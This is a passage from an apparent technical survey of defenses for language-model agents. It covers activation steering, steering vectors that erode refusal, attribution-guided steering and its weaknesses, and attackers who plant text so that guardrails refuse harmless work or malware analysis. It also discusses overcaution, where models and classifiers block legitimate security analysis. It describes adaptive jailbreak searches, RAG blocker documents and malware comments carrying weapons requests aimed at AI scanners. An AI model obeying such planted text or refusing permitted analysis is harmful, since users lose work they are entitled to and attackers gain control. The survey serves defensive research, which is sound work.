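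On AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, CounterSteer reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 47.5% to 7.9% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9% to 7.2% on Qwen3-30B. Both models kept about 94% of their performance on harmless tasks. Performance fell more in some other settings. For example, the largest model tested kept only 79% on a harder set of tasks.

Russinovich then tried a series of increasingly well-informed attackers, mostly against gpt-oss-20b:

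- **Replaying known attacks.** None of 2,052 attempts with texts that had succeeded in a public contest worked, compared with 128 on the undefended model.
- **Rewriting injections against the live agent.** An automated attacker succeeded 17.5% of the time, down from 67.3% without the defense. On Qwen3-30B the rate fell from 73.0% to 18.8%.
- **Rebuilding the vector from the published method.** The attacker optimized suffixes against their own copy of the defense, and none of 12 attempts succeeded. Without the defense, 5 of 12 did.
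- **Knowing the exact vector and strength.** Optimized suffixes succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

Knowing the vector helped the attacker so little partly because CounterSteer makes no decision that an attacker could reverse. The attacker could still try to weaken the edit by making h longer, because CounterSteer rotates a longer h less for the same k. A 25% increase in length would have restored some attacks, but the best text Russinovich found increased it by only about 1%.

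CounterSteer is weak, though, against parameter manipulation, an attack in which the agent uses the right tool but puts the attacker's content into it, for example by paying a false item on a bill. A search over 24 wordings broke the defense in 13 of 18 such cases, compared with 3 of 18 when the aim was to make the agent call a different tool. The successful wordings were bland corrections that barely resembled instructions, so subtracting the direction for instructions had little effect on them. CounterSteer applies the same intervention to every input, but the effect varies with the text, so attackers can search for text on which it is small.

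The comparison with a gated rival is closer than the argument for constant steering would suggest. AGRI uses a probe to decide when to insert prepared text at the start of the model's reasoning. Russinovich built his own version from its published description and ran both on gpt-oss-20b:

| Defense | Successful injections, fixed attacks | Successful injections, adaptive attacker | Harmless performance kept |
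|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 14.3% | 78.0% |

AGRI was slightly safer on this model but reduced performance on harmless tasks considerably more. On Qwen3-30B, it let through more attacks than CounterSteer (10.0% against 7.2%) but did not reduce performance on harmless tasks. A gate therefore isn't necessarily the weaker design, even against an adaptive attacker. By contrast, PromptGuard-2, a classifier that operates on the text itself, stopped more than half of the fixed attacks on gpt-oss-20b but gave almost no protection against the adaptive attacker.

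Russinovich tested his own defense, and some of the attacks were quite limited. The optimized attacks could only add suffixes, and the automated attacker had only six rounds to rewrite its injections. But about five sixths of that attacker's successes on gpt-oss-20b came from its initial injections, so those rounds of rewriting added little.

### When constant steering makes a model less safe

A constant vector that points in the wrong direction does damage even without an attacker. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied vectors meant for other purposes, such as making a model more open or more likely to agree with the user. They applied these vectors to six models and measured how often the models answered harmful requests.

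The largest effect in the researchers' main example came from a vector for "self-awareness" on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. It raised the attack success rate on undisguised harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Adding simple jailbreak templates raised the rate to 80%. Without a jailbreak, most vectors changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and some made the model safer.

Li and colleagues compared each vector with the model's refusal direction. Vectors that pointed partly against it raised the attack success rate, and those that pointed partly along it lowered the rate. What a vector was supposed to mean had little to do with its effect. In five of the six models, alignment with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one of the jailbreak templates. The smallest model showed no such pattern.

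The harm thus comes from the vector's direction, not its constant strength. A gate would limit the harm to the prompts that open it, but the model would be just as easy to jailbreak on those prompts. The finding also makes SafeSteer's negative coefficient look riskier. Its safety vector seems likely to point partly along the refusal direction. If it does, steering the opposite way on inputs that look safe should weaken refusal for an attacker who has fooled the classifier.

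Li and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the part of a vector v that lies along the refusal direction r. If r has length 1, the corrected vector is

v' = v − (v·r)r.

A developer can make this correction once for a fixed vector and test the result before release. SafeSteer computes a new vector and a new coefficient for every input, so its developers would have to check the combinations an attacker might be able to produce.

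## Attribution-guided steering

A steering vector built from whole examples reflects a lot of irrelevant content. If an image jailbreaks a model because of a few patches, a vector computed from the entire image also reflects the other patches. Some newer methods therefore score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, which is called *attribution*, and build the vector from the highest-scoring parts.

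Attackers can manipulate attributions, but the three systems described here compute theirs in advance, where a user can't reach them. One of them, ASTRA, still sets its steering strength from the live input, and on one model an attacker who knew the defense overcame most of its protection.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output measures how much it changes when one part of the input changes slightly. This can be a poor measure of importance, because once a model is very confident, a small change to even a decisive word hardly affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The score for part i is

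IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

For example, the function f(x, y) = x + xy outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 8 at the input (2, 3). Points on the path between them have the form (2t, 3t), where t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x is 1 + y = 1 + 3t, which averages 2.5, so x's score is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The gradient for y is x = 2t, which averages 1, so y's score is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 8, the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

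The input (4, 1) also has an output of 8, but its scores are 6 and 2. Attacks on attributions rely on being able to change the scores without changing the output. The scores also don't show interactions between variables. At (2, 3), the term xy contributes 6, and integrated gradients gives each variable half of it, although neither contributes anything to that term alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledge that their method doesn't explain interactions or the logic a network uses.

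### Steering away from adversarial images

ASTRA protects models that accept images as well as text. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) built its steering vector as follows:

1. They altered the pixels of 16 ordinary images so that the images made the model answer harmful requests.
2. For each image, they hid random sets of image tokens (the patches into which the model divides a picture) 96 times. Each time, they recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer by agreeing.
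3. They fitted a linear model to these results and used its weight for each token as that token's attribution score.
4. They hid the 15 highest-scoring tokens and measured the change in the model's hidden state. The average change across the images gave the vector v.

ASTRA computes no attributions once it is running. It compares the live hidden state h with v and subtracts some amount of v:

h' = h − α · max(|h| · cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · v/|v|.

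Here h₀ is the average hidden state on a set of ordinary images. Hidden states tend to cluster far from zero, so without subtracting h₀ they would all seem to point in nearly the same direction. ASTRA subtracts more of v the closer the corrected state's direction is to v, and subtracts nothing when the cosine is zero or negative.

Attribution made the vector much more effective. When the images were altered least, attacks on Qwen2-VL succeeded 67% of the time without a defense, 47% with a vector built from whole images, and 6% with ASTRA's vector. ASTRA also reduced the success rate of GCG's text suffixes, which it wasn't built to stop, from 58% to 9% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 31% on Qwen2-VL.

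The researchers then tested an attacker with white-box access to the model and the defense, including v, h₀ and α. This attacker optimized 30 new images against the defended model. The table gives attack success rates for harmful requests, with ranges across four limits on how far the attacker could alter an image.

| Model | No defense | ASTRA, ordinary attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
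| MiniGPT-4 | 45–54% | 9–15% | 14–25% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 52–56% | 5–14% | 30–35% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67–76% | 5–18% | 58–69% |

Wang, Wang and Zhang conclude that ASTRA still provides robust protection in most cases. This seems fair for MiniGPT-4, where the adaptive attacker did no better than unaltered images did without any defense, when the model answered about 25% of the harmful requests. But Qwen2-VL answered none of the requests with unaltered images, and the adaptive attacker's success rate was still more than four fifths of the rate against the undefended model. ASTRA did better on Qwen2-VL in a test of toxic language, where the adaptive attack produced average toxicity scores of 9–25%, compared with 50–56% without the defense.

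The adaptive images may have lowered the cosine until ASTRA subtracted little or nothing, or they may have caused harmful answers through some direction other than v. We can't tell which from the success rates. In either case, the attacker was manipulating the live hidden state, as with any conditional steering, and ASTRA's use of attribution neither caused the weakness nor prevented it.

### Constant vectors from influential words

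GrAInS uses integrated gradients to steer both text models and models that accept images. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, start with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. A pair might consist of a polite answer and a toxic one. The quantity they attribute is the model's relative preference between the two:

f(x) = log P(preferred | x) − log P(dispreferred | x).

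A token with a positive score pushes the model toward the preferred response, and one with a negative score pushes it toward the other. GrAInS hides the most positive tokens (three for text models) and records how the hidden state changes, then does the same with the most negative ones. It uses principal component analysis to find the main direction of each kind of change across 50 examples, then subtracts the direction for the negative tokens from the direction for the positive tokens to get v.

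At run time, GrAInS adds λv to the hidden state at each layer, with a constant strength λ, and then restores the state's original length. This slows the model by less than 4%. GrAInS is static once deployed. The paper describes the method as "input-sensitive", but that applies only to how it constructs the vector.

On Llama 3.1, GrAInS raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 34.2% to 47.4%. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 percentage points, while a simpler steering method lowered it by 17.8 points. So selecting tokens carefully can make constant steering do much less damage to a model's other abilities. But the researchers didn't test GrAInS against an attacker trying to defeat it, so these results don't show how well it would hold up as a defense.

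Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (July 2026) adapted GrAInS to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user or an authority who is wrong, in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They took 285 multiple-choice questions with four options and added a fictional expert who endorsed a wrong answer. They wrote one prompt for each of the three wrong answers to a question, 855 in total, then arranged the prompts in six ways and gave them to five models.

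They first used integrated gradients to diagnose the problem. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, the text about the expert received a larger share of the attribution when the model followed the expert than when it answered correctly. To build a vector, they took up to 50 cases in which the model had followed the expert, replaced the five highest-scoring tokens in each with blanks, and averaged the resulting change in the hidden state at one late layer. They added the same multiple of this vector for every prompt, so this method also computes no attributions at run time.

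Steering made models choose the expert's wrong answer less often in all 30 combinations, and in the best case the rate fell from 96.1% to 25.1%. However, a model that picked one of the four letters at random would also match the expert 25% of the time, as would one that always picked the same letter, if the correct answers were evenly spread. A model that ignored the expert, got 70% of the questions right and spread its mistakes evenly would match the expert only 10% of the time.

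The best results for four of the five models were between 24.3% and 25.3%. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues take this as a sign that steering suppressed deference, but one would expect the same results if steering had damaged the models' ability to answer at all. They didn't report accuracy after steering, which would distinguish the two explanations. They also chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest rate on a sample of the same questions, which would favor settings that break the model.

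The printed formula adds to this doubt because its vector points from the state without the influential tokens toward the state with them. Adding it should, if anything, strengthen those tokens' influence. The paper's diagnosis is therefore more convincing than its proposed fix. As with GrAInS, the researchers didn't test the method against anyone trying to get around it.

### Reaching the attributions through the data

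Users of these three systems can't affect which tokens the attribution step selected, because that step ended before they use the system. Someone who could alter the examples used to build the vector could add ones in which the highest-scoring tokens have nothing to do with the unwanted behavior, or change existing ones so that the method hides the wrong tokens. None of the three papers tested such an attack.

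The damage one bad example could do depends on how the method combines examples. Suppose 49 honest examples each give a change of length 1 in the same direction, and an attacker controls a fiftieth whose change is at right angles to theirs. If the method averages the changes, the attacker's change needs a length of 49 to count as much as the others together. Principal component analysis, in its simplest form, weights examples by the square of their length, so a length of 7 would be enough, since 7² = 49. Real examples vary much more, but GrAInS may be easier to corrupt in this way than the two methods that use averages.

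An outsider would have little chance to try this on ASTRA, because its developers make their own adversarial images. GrAInS and the sycophancy method use existing datasets, which someone else could have altered. But a developer can inspect 50 examples by hand and test the result before release, as with any fixed vector.

### Changing an explanation without changing the answer

The best evidence that attackers can manipulate attributions comes from image classifiers. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made tiny changes to 512 correctly classified images, searching for changes that would shift the attributions as much as possible without changing the label. In one case, they moved the explanation's focus from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

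Even random noise that changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels replaced, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important. Deliberate changes were far more effective. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three attribution methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the attributions match a picture of the attacker's choice. If A(x) is the attribution map and g(x) is the network's output, their attack changes the image x to an image z that minimizes

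|A(z) − A_target|² + γ · |g(z) − g(x)|².

The first term rewards a map that resembles the target, the second penalizes any change in the output, and the constant γ sets the balance between them. The attack needs white-box access and a few thousand steps of optimization. It worked on all six attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients. In one example, an altered photo of a dog produced an attribution map that resembled that of a cat, while the network's output stayed almost the same.

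The cause is similar to what happens in the toy function's move from (2, 3) to (4, 1). Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In many networks this surface bends sharply, so a very small step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the problem by computing attributions on a smoothed copy of the network, whose surface bends more gently. These attributions were substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly.

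Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the attribution methods may correctly describe how the network treats the altered image, in which case the network is fragile rather than the methods. This distinction does little to help a defense, because the attacker chooses which image the network receives.

### Defenses that attribute live inputs

These attacks directly threaten defenses that compute attributions for each input. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes one such defense, a detector for manipulated images. The detector applies integrated gradients to each image, hides the highest-scoring pixels, and checks whether the label changes. The researchers found that ordinary images usually keep their label, while manipulated ones tend to lose it because a few pixels are responsible for the wrong answer. An attacker could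 try to evade the detector by making the wrong answer depend on many pixels. Jha and colleagues, citing Ghorbani and colleagues, accept that attackers can target the classifier and the attribution step separately.

Attacks on language models can defeat attribution based on the first word of the answer if the attacker's intended answer begins with the word the model would have used anyway. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) describes a defense that looks for the parts of an image that carry a prompt injection and masks them. A common way to find them is to compute which image tokens influenced the first word, but when the attack leaves that word unchanged, the word's gradient contains little information about the attack. Some existing jailbreaks use an innocent opening of this kind. The defense instead measures how image tokens affect the model's hidden states, and it stopped more of these jailbreaks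 than the first-word method did.

However, live attribution doesn't always fail. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defense that looks for the causes of an AI agent's tool calls to catch those that come from a prompt injection. The paper reports that the attack success rate stayed low when an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks, and suggests this is because the components that make the decision see only a restricted part of the context. The defense doesn't steer the model's hidden state, so this result doesn't show that steering based on live attributions would be equally robust.

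If someone built a steering system that computed attributions for each live input, the image attacks would be a good reason to expect it to be vulnerable, but they wouldn't prove it. Those attacks kept a classifier's label fixed, while a jailbreak has to keep a whole harmful answer intact. They also relied on tiny changes to pixels, which have no equivalent in text. And changing the attribution scores would affect the steering only if it changed which tokens the system selected.

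Some evidence suggests that attributions on text are unstable too. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the first token of a prompt, which usually belonged to neutral introductory text, received the highest attribution score in 37.4% of responses from one model but only 0.1% from another. An attacker might use this to draw attribution away from the words that matter, but the study didn't look for a way to do so.

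### Changing the model instead

A dishonest model supplier could manipulate attributions without changing the input. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small model whose predictions were nearly uniform but whose gradients were very large for chosen words, then merged it with a normal text classifier. The classifier determined the merged model's predictions, but the small model dominated its gradients.

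On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the merged model gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time. But the simple gradient method ranked the first word of the review as the most important in 99.5% of cases, up from 8.3%. For integrated gradients, that figure rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. That method depends on how the output varies along the whole path from the baseline, and the merged model's outputs were almost the same as the original's. When the researchers also trained the original part to have small gradients, the figure for integrated gradients rose to 47.8%. On a test of logical inference between sentences, the same extra training raised it to only 5.6%.

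*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect such attacks. Real data occupies only a thin slice of all possible inputs. A model can behave normally on that slice and still have almost any gradient in the directions that lead away from it. Its supplier can therefore shape gradient-based explanations without changing the model's answers on real data.

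These attacks could matter for steering if a company builds a steering vector for a model from an untrusted supplier. The supplier could alter the model so that irrelevant tokens score highest, and methods like GrAInS would then build their vector from those tokens. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the resistance of integrated gradients suggests it would take some effort. Ordinary users can't alter the model's weights, so they can't use this attack to jailbreak it.

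### The "Attacks Meet Interpretability" detector

An older defense based on a model's internal reasoning did badly when someone other than its developers tested it. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced the defense, a detector called AmI for manipulated photos in face recognition, in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. Although the terms are similar, AmI used facial *attributes*, such as the eyes and nose, and the neurons associated with them, rather than attribution scores.

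To find the neurons for noses, for instance, Tao and colleagues swapped different noses into the same face and noted which neurons changed. They then put the same nose on different faces and noted which neurons stayed the same. The neurons that passed both tests counted as nose neurons. AmI makes a copy of the network, strengthens the neurons for facial attributes, weakens the others, and flags a photo if the copy and the original identify different people. In the original tests, it detected 94% of manipulated photos across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary ones.

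Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, defeated the detector without optimizing an attack against it. He picked a wrong identity at random, altered a photo until the original network confidently recognized that person, and checked whether the second copy made the same mistake. If it didn't, he tried again. This always worked eventually, with a median of 25 attempts, so the detector caught none of the final photos.

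This result is more compatible with the original 94% than it seems. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would correspond to a chance of about 2.7% per attempt. The detector could therefore have stopped about 97% of attempts and still failed against someone who could check the result and try again. Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to need far fewer attempts.

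Ma, Ye and Mehnaz later partly defended AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023). They found that its performance depends heavily on a setting for how much it strengthens the chosen neurons. With the default value, which Carlini had used, AmI caught 19% of one kind of attack, compared with the 97% Tao and colleagues had reported. A different value reproduced the original figure, and with a third, AmI caught all of the Carlini-style photos that had previously fooled it.

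But Ma and colleagues tuned the detector after making those photos and didn't attack the new version. The new setting may also have made AmI flag many more ordinary faces, but they gave no false-positive rate for it. An attacker who could check photos against the retuned detector would keep trying until one passed, as Carlini had done with the original.

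## Triggering a refusal on purpose

Carlini's attack worked because the detector failed to act, and most of the attacks described so far are meant to cause the same failure. Other attackers try to trigger the defense. Suppose a user asks an AI system to summarize a file in which someone else has hidden a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The system may refuse the whole task. The refusal can be a mistake, if the hidden text only resembles something dangerous, or it can be the correct response to that one sentence. Either way, the user gets no summary, and the attacker has stopped the system from reading the file.

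The refusal can come from the model, which mistakes the planted sentence for a request and declines it, or from a separate classifier that scans everything the model reads and cuts off the answer. Even if the model recognizes the planted text and ignores it, the classifier can still stop the answer. This distinction probably explains some of the large differences between test results for these attacks.

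### Short texts that block most requests

Zhang and colleagues, whose *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* first appeared in October 2024, tested four kinds of attacker:

- An attacker with white-box access to the safeguard searches for a short text and slips it into the user's requests.
- An attacker with black-box access searches for such a text using only the system's responses.
- An attacker who can supply training data fine-tunes the model on harmless questions paired with refusals.
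- An attacker who can supply training data and also reach the user's requests teaches the model to refuse whenever an ordinary-looking phrase appears.

The first two start from an openly harmful request a₀ and keep changing or deleting words. In the white-box version, the search looks for a text a that minimizes

L(a) = L_flag(a) + w₁ · length(a)² + w₂ · similarity(a, a₀).

L_flag is low when the safeguard is likely to flag harmless requests that contain a. The other terms favor short texts that no longer resemble the harmful request, so that someone inspecting the user's software is less likely to notice them.

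The table gives the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocked.

| Target | Access | Text at the end | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Even when the white-box attacker could use only English words, texts of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. Banning a list of toxic words made the texts longer but no less effective. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. Averaged over all white-box settings, the attack's success rate rose from about 76% on the first version to 93% on the third.

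GPT-4o was much harder to trigger, and texts optimized on Llama Guard 3 made it refuse only 0.7% of requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects it, but GPT-4o doesn't normally reason at length before it answers. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o is more capable and could tell that a few odd words didn't change what the user wanted. GPT-4o also resisted the training attacks better than GPT-3.5. With 20 poisoned examples and a trigger phrase, it refused 12.5% of harmless requests, while GPT-3.5 refused 77.8%.

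To block every request, these attackers have to alter something like the prompt template in the user's software, and someone with that much access could often do worse. Zhang and colleagues reply that a few odd words in a template are harder to notice than a program that stops working. They also tried two defenses designed for jailbreaks, which made the attack less successful but cut the safeguard's detection of harmful requests to below 30% and raised its false positive rate above 10%.

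Nobody seems to have published a comparable search against the classifiers that guard the commercial models of 2026. The evidence on newer systems comes from cruder attacks that plant openly alarming text. If a classifier flags such text wherever it appears, an attacker needs to search only when the text has to be short or inconspicuous.

### Planting text where a system will look

An attacker who can't tamper with the user's software may still be able to write something the model reads. Many applications search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the user's question. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that adding a single "blocker" document to the collection can make such a system refuse to answer a particular question. The black-box search for blocker documents had to query the target system many times, and the resulting documents were easy to detect.

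*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no queries to the model. Each planted text resembles a question that users are likely to ask, so the system retrieves it. The text then presents a forbidden request as the new question to answer. The researchers framed the request this way because a model might otherwise ignore it and answer the user from the other documents.

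Suo and colleagues planted one text per targeted question in a collection of 5.2 million texts, which made GPT-4 fail to answer 79% of those questions. On two other collections, the rate was about 25%. They had already removed questions that the system couldn't answer without an attack. However, their measure seems to count answers like "I don't know" as well as safety refusals, so the planted texts may have caused some of the failures by displacing useful documents. GPT-4 and the other models they tested are also several generations old.

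### Anthropic's test string

Until recently, attackers could force a refusal from Anthropic's models without any dangerous content. Since Claude 4, the company's classifiers have been able to stop an answer partway through. The developer's software then receives a refusal code but no message to show the user, and it may have to clean up a partial answer. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that Anthropic documented a fixed string that always caused such a refusal, so that developers could test their software without writing forbidden prompts.

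The string worked anywhere in the model's input, so anyone who could get it into a support ticket, web page, log file or shared chat could stop an application from answering. Chat applications usually resend the saved conversation with every new message, so the refusals often continued for as long as the string stayed in the history. Anthropic recommended resetting the conversation after a refusal, but an application that didn't do this could stay blocked until someone removed the text.

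Frichette also says that a user could put the string in their own session to stop an automated compliance check, and that an outsider could use it to find out whether a product ran on Claude. He considers this a risk in how applications handle untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude. He says Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, and the string no longer causes a refusal.

This mechanism made almost no errors on ordinary traffic, since hardly anyone would type the string by accident. But anyone who knew the string could trigger a refusal at will. Anthropic could have avoided this by giving developers a test setting that they send separately from the text, so a document couldn't imitate it.

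### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

Security teams now give many suspicious files to language models, which are good at working out what deliberately confusing code does. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces attempts to interfere with this analysis back to January 2025, when a simple malicious script included a comment telling AI systems that it was harmless. Nine other scripts, from at least four actors, reused the comment word for word. These attackers were attempting suppression, since they wanted the model to call the file safe.

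In June 2026, attackers tried to trigger refusals. The security company Socket found malicious Python packages, many of them for bioinformatics or AI, that carried Hades, a variant of the Shai-Hulud malware that stole login keys and other credentials from software developers. SC Media reports that Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages and then another 23 infected package versions.

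The malware's main file opened with a long comment that contained fake system instructions and asked for help with biological and nuclear weapons. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the text had no effect on the malware. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis by Socket, which concludes that the attackers wrote the comment for AI tools that read the beginning of a file.

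The security company ESET found a shorter version of the same trick, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script used against a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments asks for help building a nuclear weapon, while the script itself installs a program that downloads more malware. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that the group usually targets transportation and energy and has handed victims over to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

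No public report identifies a real victim whose AI scanner missed malware because of such text. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that the reports on GuardBreaker don't name any model or product that it got past. They show what the attackers tried to do, but not that it worked. The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because an organization whose scanner refused a file and then let it through might never discover the reason.

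### The same file in different systems

The security company JFrog tested whether planted text could stop AI models from analyzing a file. Its researchers gave several models the same Shai-Hulud file, which began with text that looked like classified documents about weapon systems (Cohen, 2026, *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*). They used chatbots, programming interfaces and a coding agent, and also ran a model locally.

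Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the hidden code and the planted text.

Cohen reports that in the blocked cases, the models had often produced part of a correct analysis, including mentions of the suspicious code and even the planted text, before a separate guardrail replaced the unfinished answer with a refusal. A model better at recognizing malware would not have helped, because the guardrail would have removed its answer too. A wide safety margin should make such blocks more common.

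If a guardrail scans the whole file, the text can trigger it from anywhere in the file. Putting the text at the top helps the attacker mainly against tools that read a file in order, which may stop before they reach any code.

JFrog tested only one file, and Cohen warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Fetterman studied 84 samples from four malware families and reports that the best techniques influenced the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers all ways of interfering with AI analysis, including claims that a file is harmless, so the rate for refusals alone could be quite different.

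### When planted text doesn't work

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found no effect from text much like that in the malware. In March and April 2026, Guzmán Lorenzo asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what ordinary JavaScript did, with various additions to the code, including legal threats, misleading comments and text about weapons. In all seven tests of such inert content, the model recognized it as unused code or prompt injection and continued with the task.

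These were exploratory tests with a single run per condition, so they can't rule out occasional refusals. They also seem to conflict with JFrog's results, since both studies used Claude inside the coding agent Claude Code. But the planted texts differed, and Anthropic may have changed its models or classifiers between April and June. The two studies don't show which difference mattered.

Code that behaved like malware did cause refusals. When Guzmán Lorenzo added readable functions that assembled stolen credentials or ransom notes, Opus 4.6 refused in all three runs, and so did the smaller Haiku 4.5. An alarming name wasn't enough, as the model classified a function named after credential theft as harmless when it only calculated a distance. After he disguised the malware-like functions, the model stopped refusing and analyzed them in detail.

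How the user described the task also mattered. Given code that contained no malware, Opus 4.6 refused in none of five runs when the request was worded ordinarily, but in all five when the request presented the task as security work. Security analysts naturally describe their work this way, so they may get more refusals than other users even when nobody has planted anything to trigger them.

The study counted refusals by searching for words such as "malware" and "do not run", which could also appear in a helpful warning. Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic count each time, but the difference between a refusal and a warning is important for a scanner. If a model refuses because it has identified a file as malware, the security team has learned what it needed to know, so adding malware-like functions to real malware would often backfire. The technique would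 be more useful to someone who wanted to stop an AI assistant from working on a harmless project.

Software developers have also tried to provoke refusals to protect their own code from AI analysis. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave ten Python programs an insecure code fragment that never runs, with prominent warnings. They asked two small models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, to analyze each program three times. Each refused in some, but fewer than half, of its 30 responses. Acoda's final version reached a success rate of up to 70% on larger models, but this figure counts misunderstandings of the code as well as refusals.

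Conventional scanners don't refuse anything, and Socket says they still detect Hades by its code and behavior. Cohen lists several signs that exposed the JFrog file without any AI. For instance, a package that supposedly contained only type definitions ran code when installed. Fetterman adds that the planted text has to be readable to influence a language model, so a scanner can look for it too. But attackers can change the wording, and a rule that treated all such text as proof of malware would also flag harmless files, such as AI safety test questions.

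### Defenses that learn surface cues

Some defenses refuse harmless text because they learned to recognize the surface features of attacks rather than the attacker's intent. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) by changing one superficial feature of harmless prompts at a time.

Li and colleagues first put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. On one benchmark, a version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second questions. The undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. Injected instructions usually come late in the training examples, so the model could do well in training by learning to treat whatever came second as an injection. If so, an attacker might be able to block a user's question by placing another harmless question before it, although they didn't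 test this.

They also tested five separate detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Li and colleagues attribute this gap of about 50 percentage points to a single word, but the two sets contained different prompts.

They also removed the words from the same prompts, which is a better test. LakeraGuard's rate fell only to 47.7%. ProtectAIv2's fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, while a detector from Deepset still flagged almost everything. So particular words strongly influence some detectors, but others react mostly to something else in the prompts. An attacker might therefore need to find out first which detector is in use.

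Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless examples that look like attacks. This should make crude triggers less effective, but an attacker who optimizes text against the retrained defense could probably still find triggers that work.

### What a scanner should do with a refusal

Planted text is most dangerous when the software around the model treats the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. If a scanner reports a problem only when the model describes one, a refusal has the same effect as a clean verdict. Cohen therefore recommends treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to conventional analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run safely) or a person. ESET also advises running further checks when output is missing, and says no single language model should decide whether code is safe.

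If scanners treated every refusal as proof of malware, an attacker could get someone else's harmless project rejected by adding a comment that triggers a refusal. The planted text is still useful evidence, as Cohen points out, because honest programmers have little reason to write instructions to a malware scanner. But it shows only that somebody tampered with the file, so further checks have to establish what the file does.

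Attackers can also exploit the time that further checks take. Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 files a day and refuses 0.5% of them by accident, so people have to review 50. An attacker who uploads 1,000 harmless files with planted text would raise that to about 1,050. ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents toward actions that need human review. Running automatic checks first would reduce reviewers' workload. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how attackers can also exhaust a guardrail's computing capacity without causing a refusal.

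Scanners can also try to prevent the refusal. Cohen and Fetterman both recommend presenting the file to the model as evidence to examine, clearly separated from the analyst's instructions. This should help when the model would otherwise mistake the planted text for a request. It isn't guaranteed to work, and it may not help against a classifier that scans the whole input.

Removing comments before analysis would have kept the planted text in both Hades and GuardBreaker away from the model and the classifier. Attackers could respond by moving the text into variable names or other parts of the code that the scanner needs to analyze. Analyzing a file in pieces would at least limit a refusal to the piece with the planted text, though the model might miss connections between parts of the program.

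### Refusing only when an injection would work

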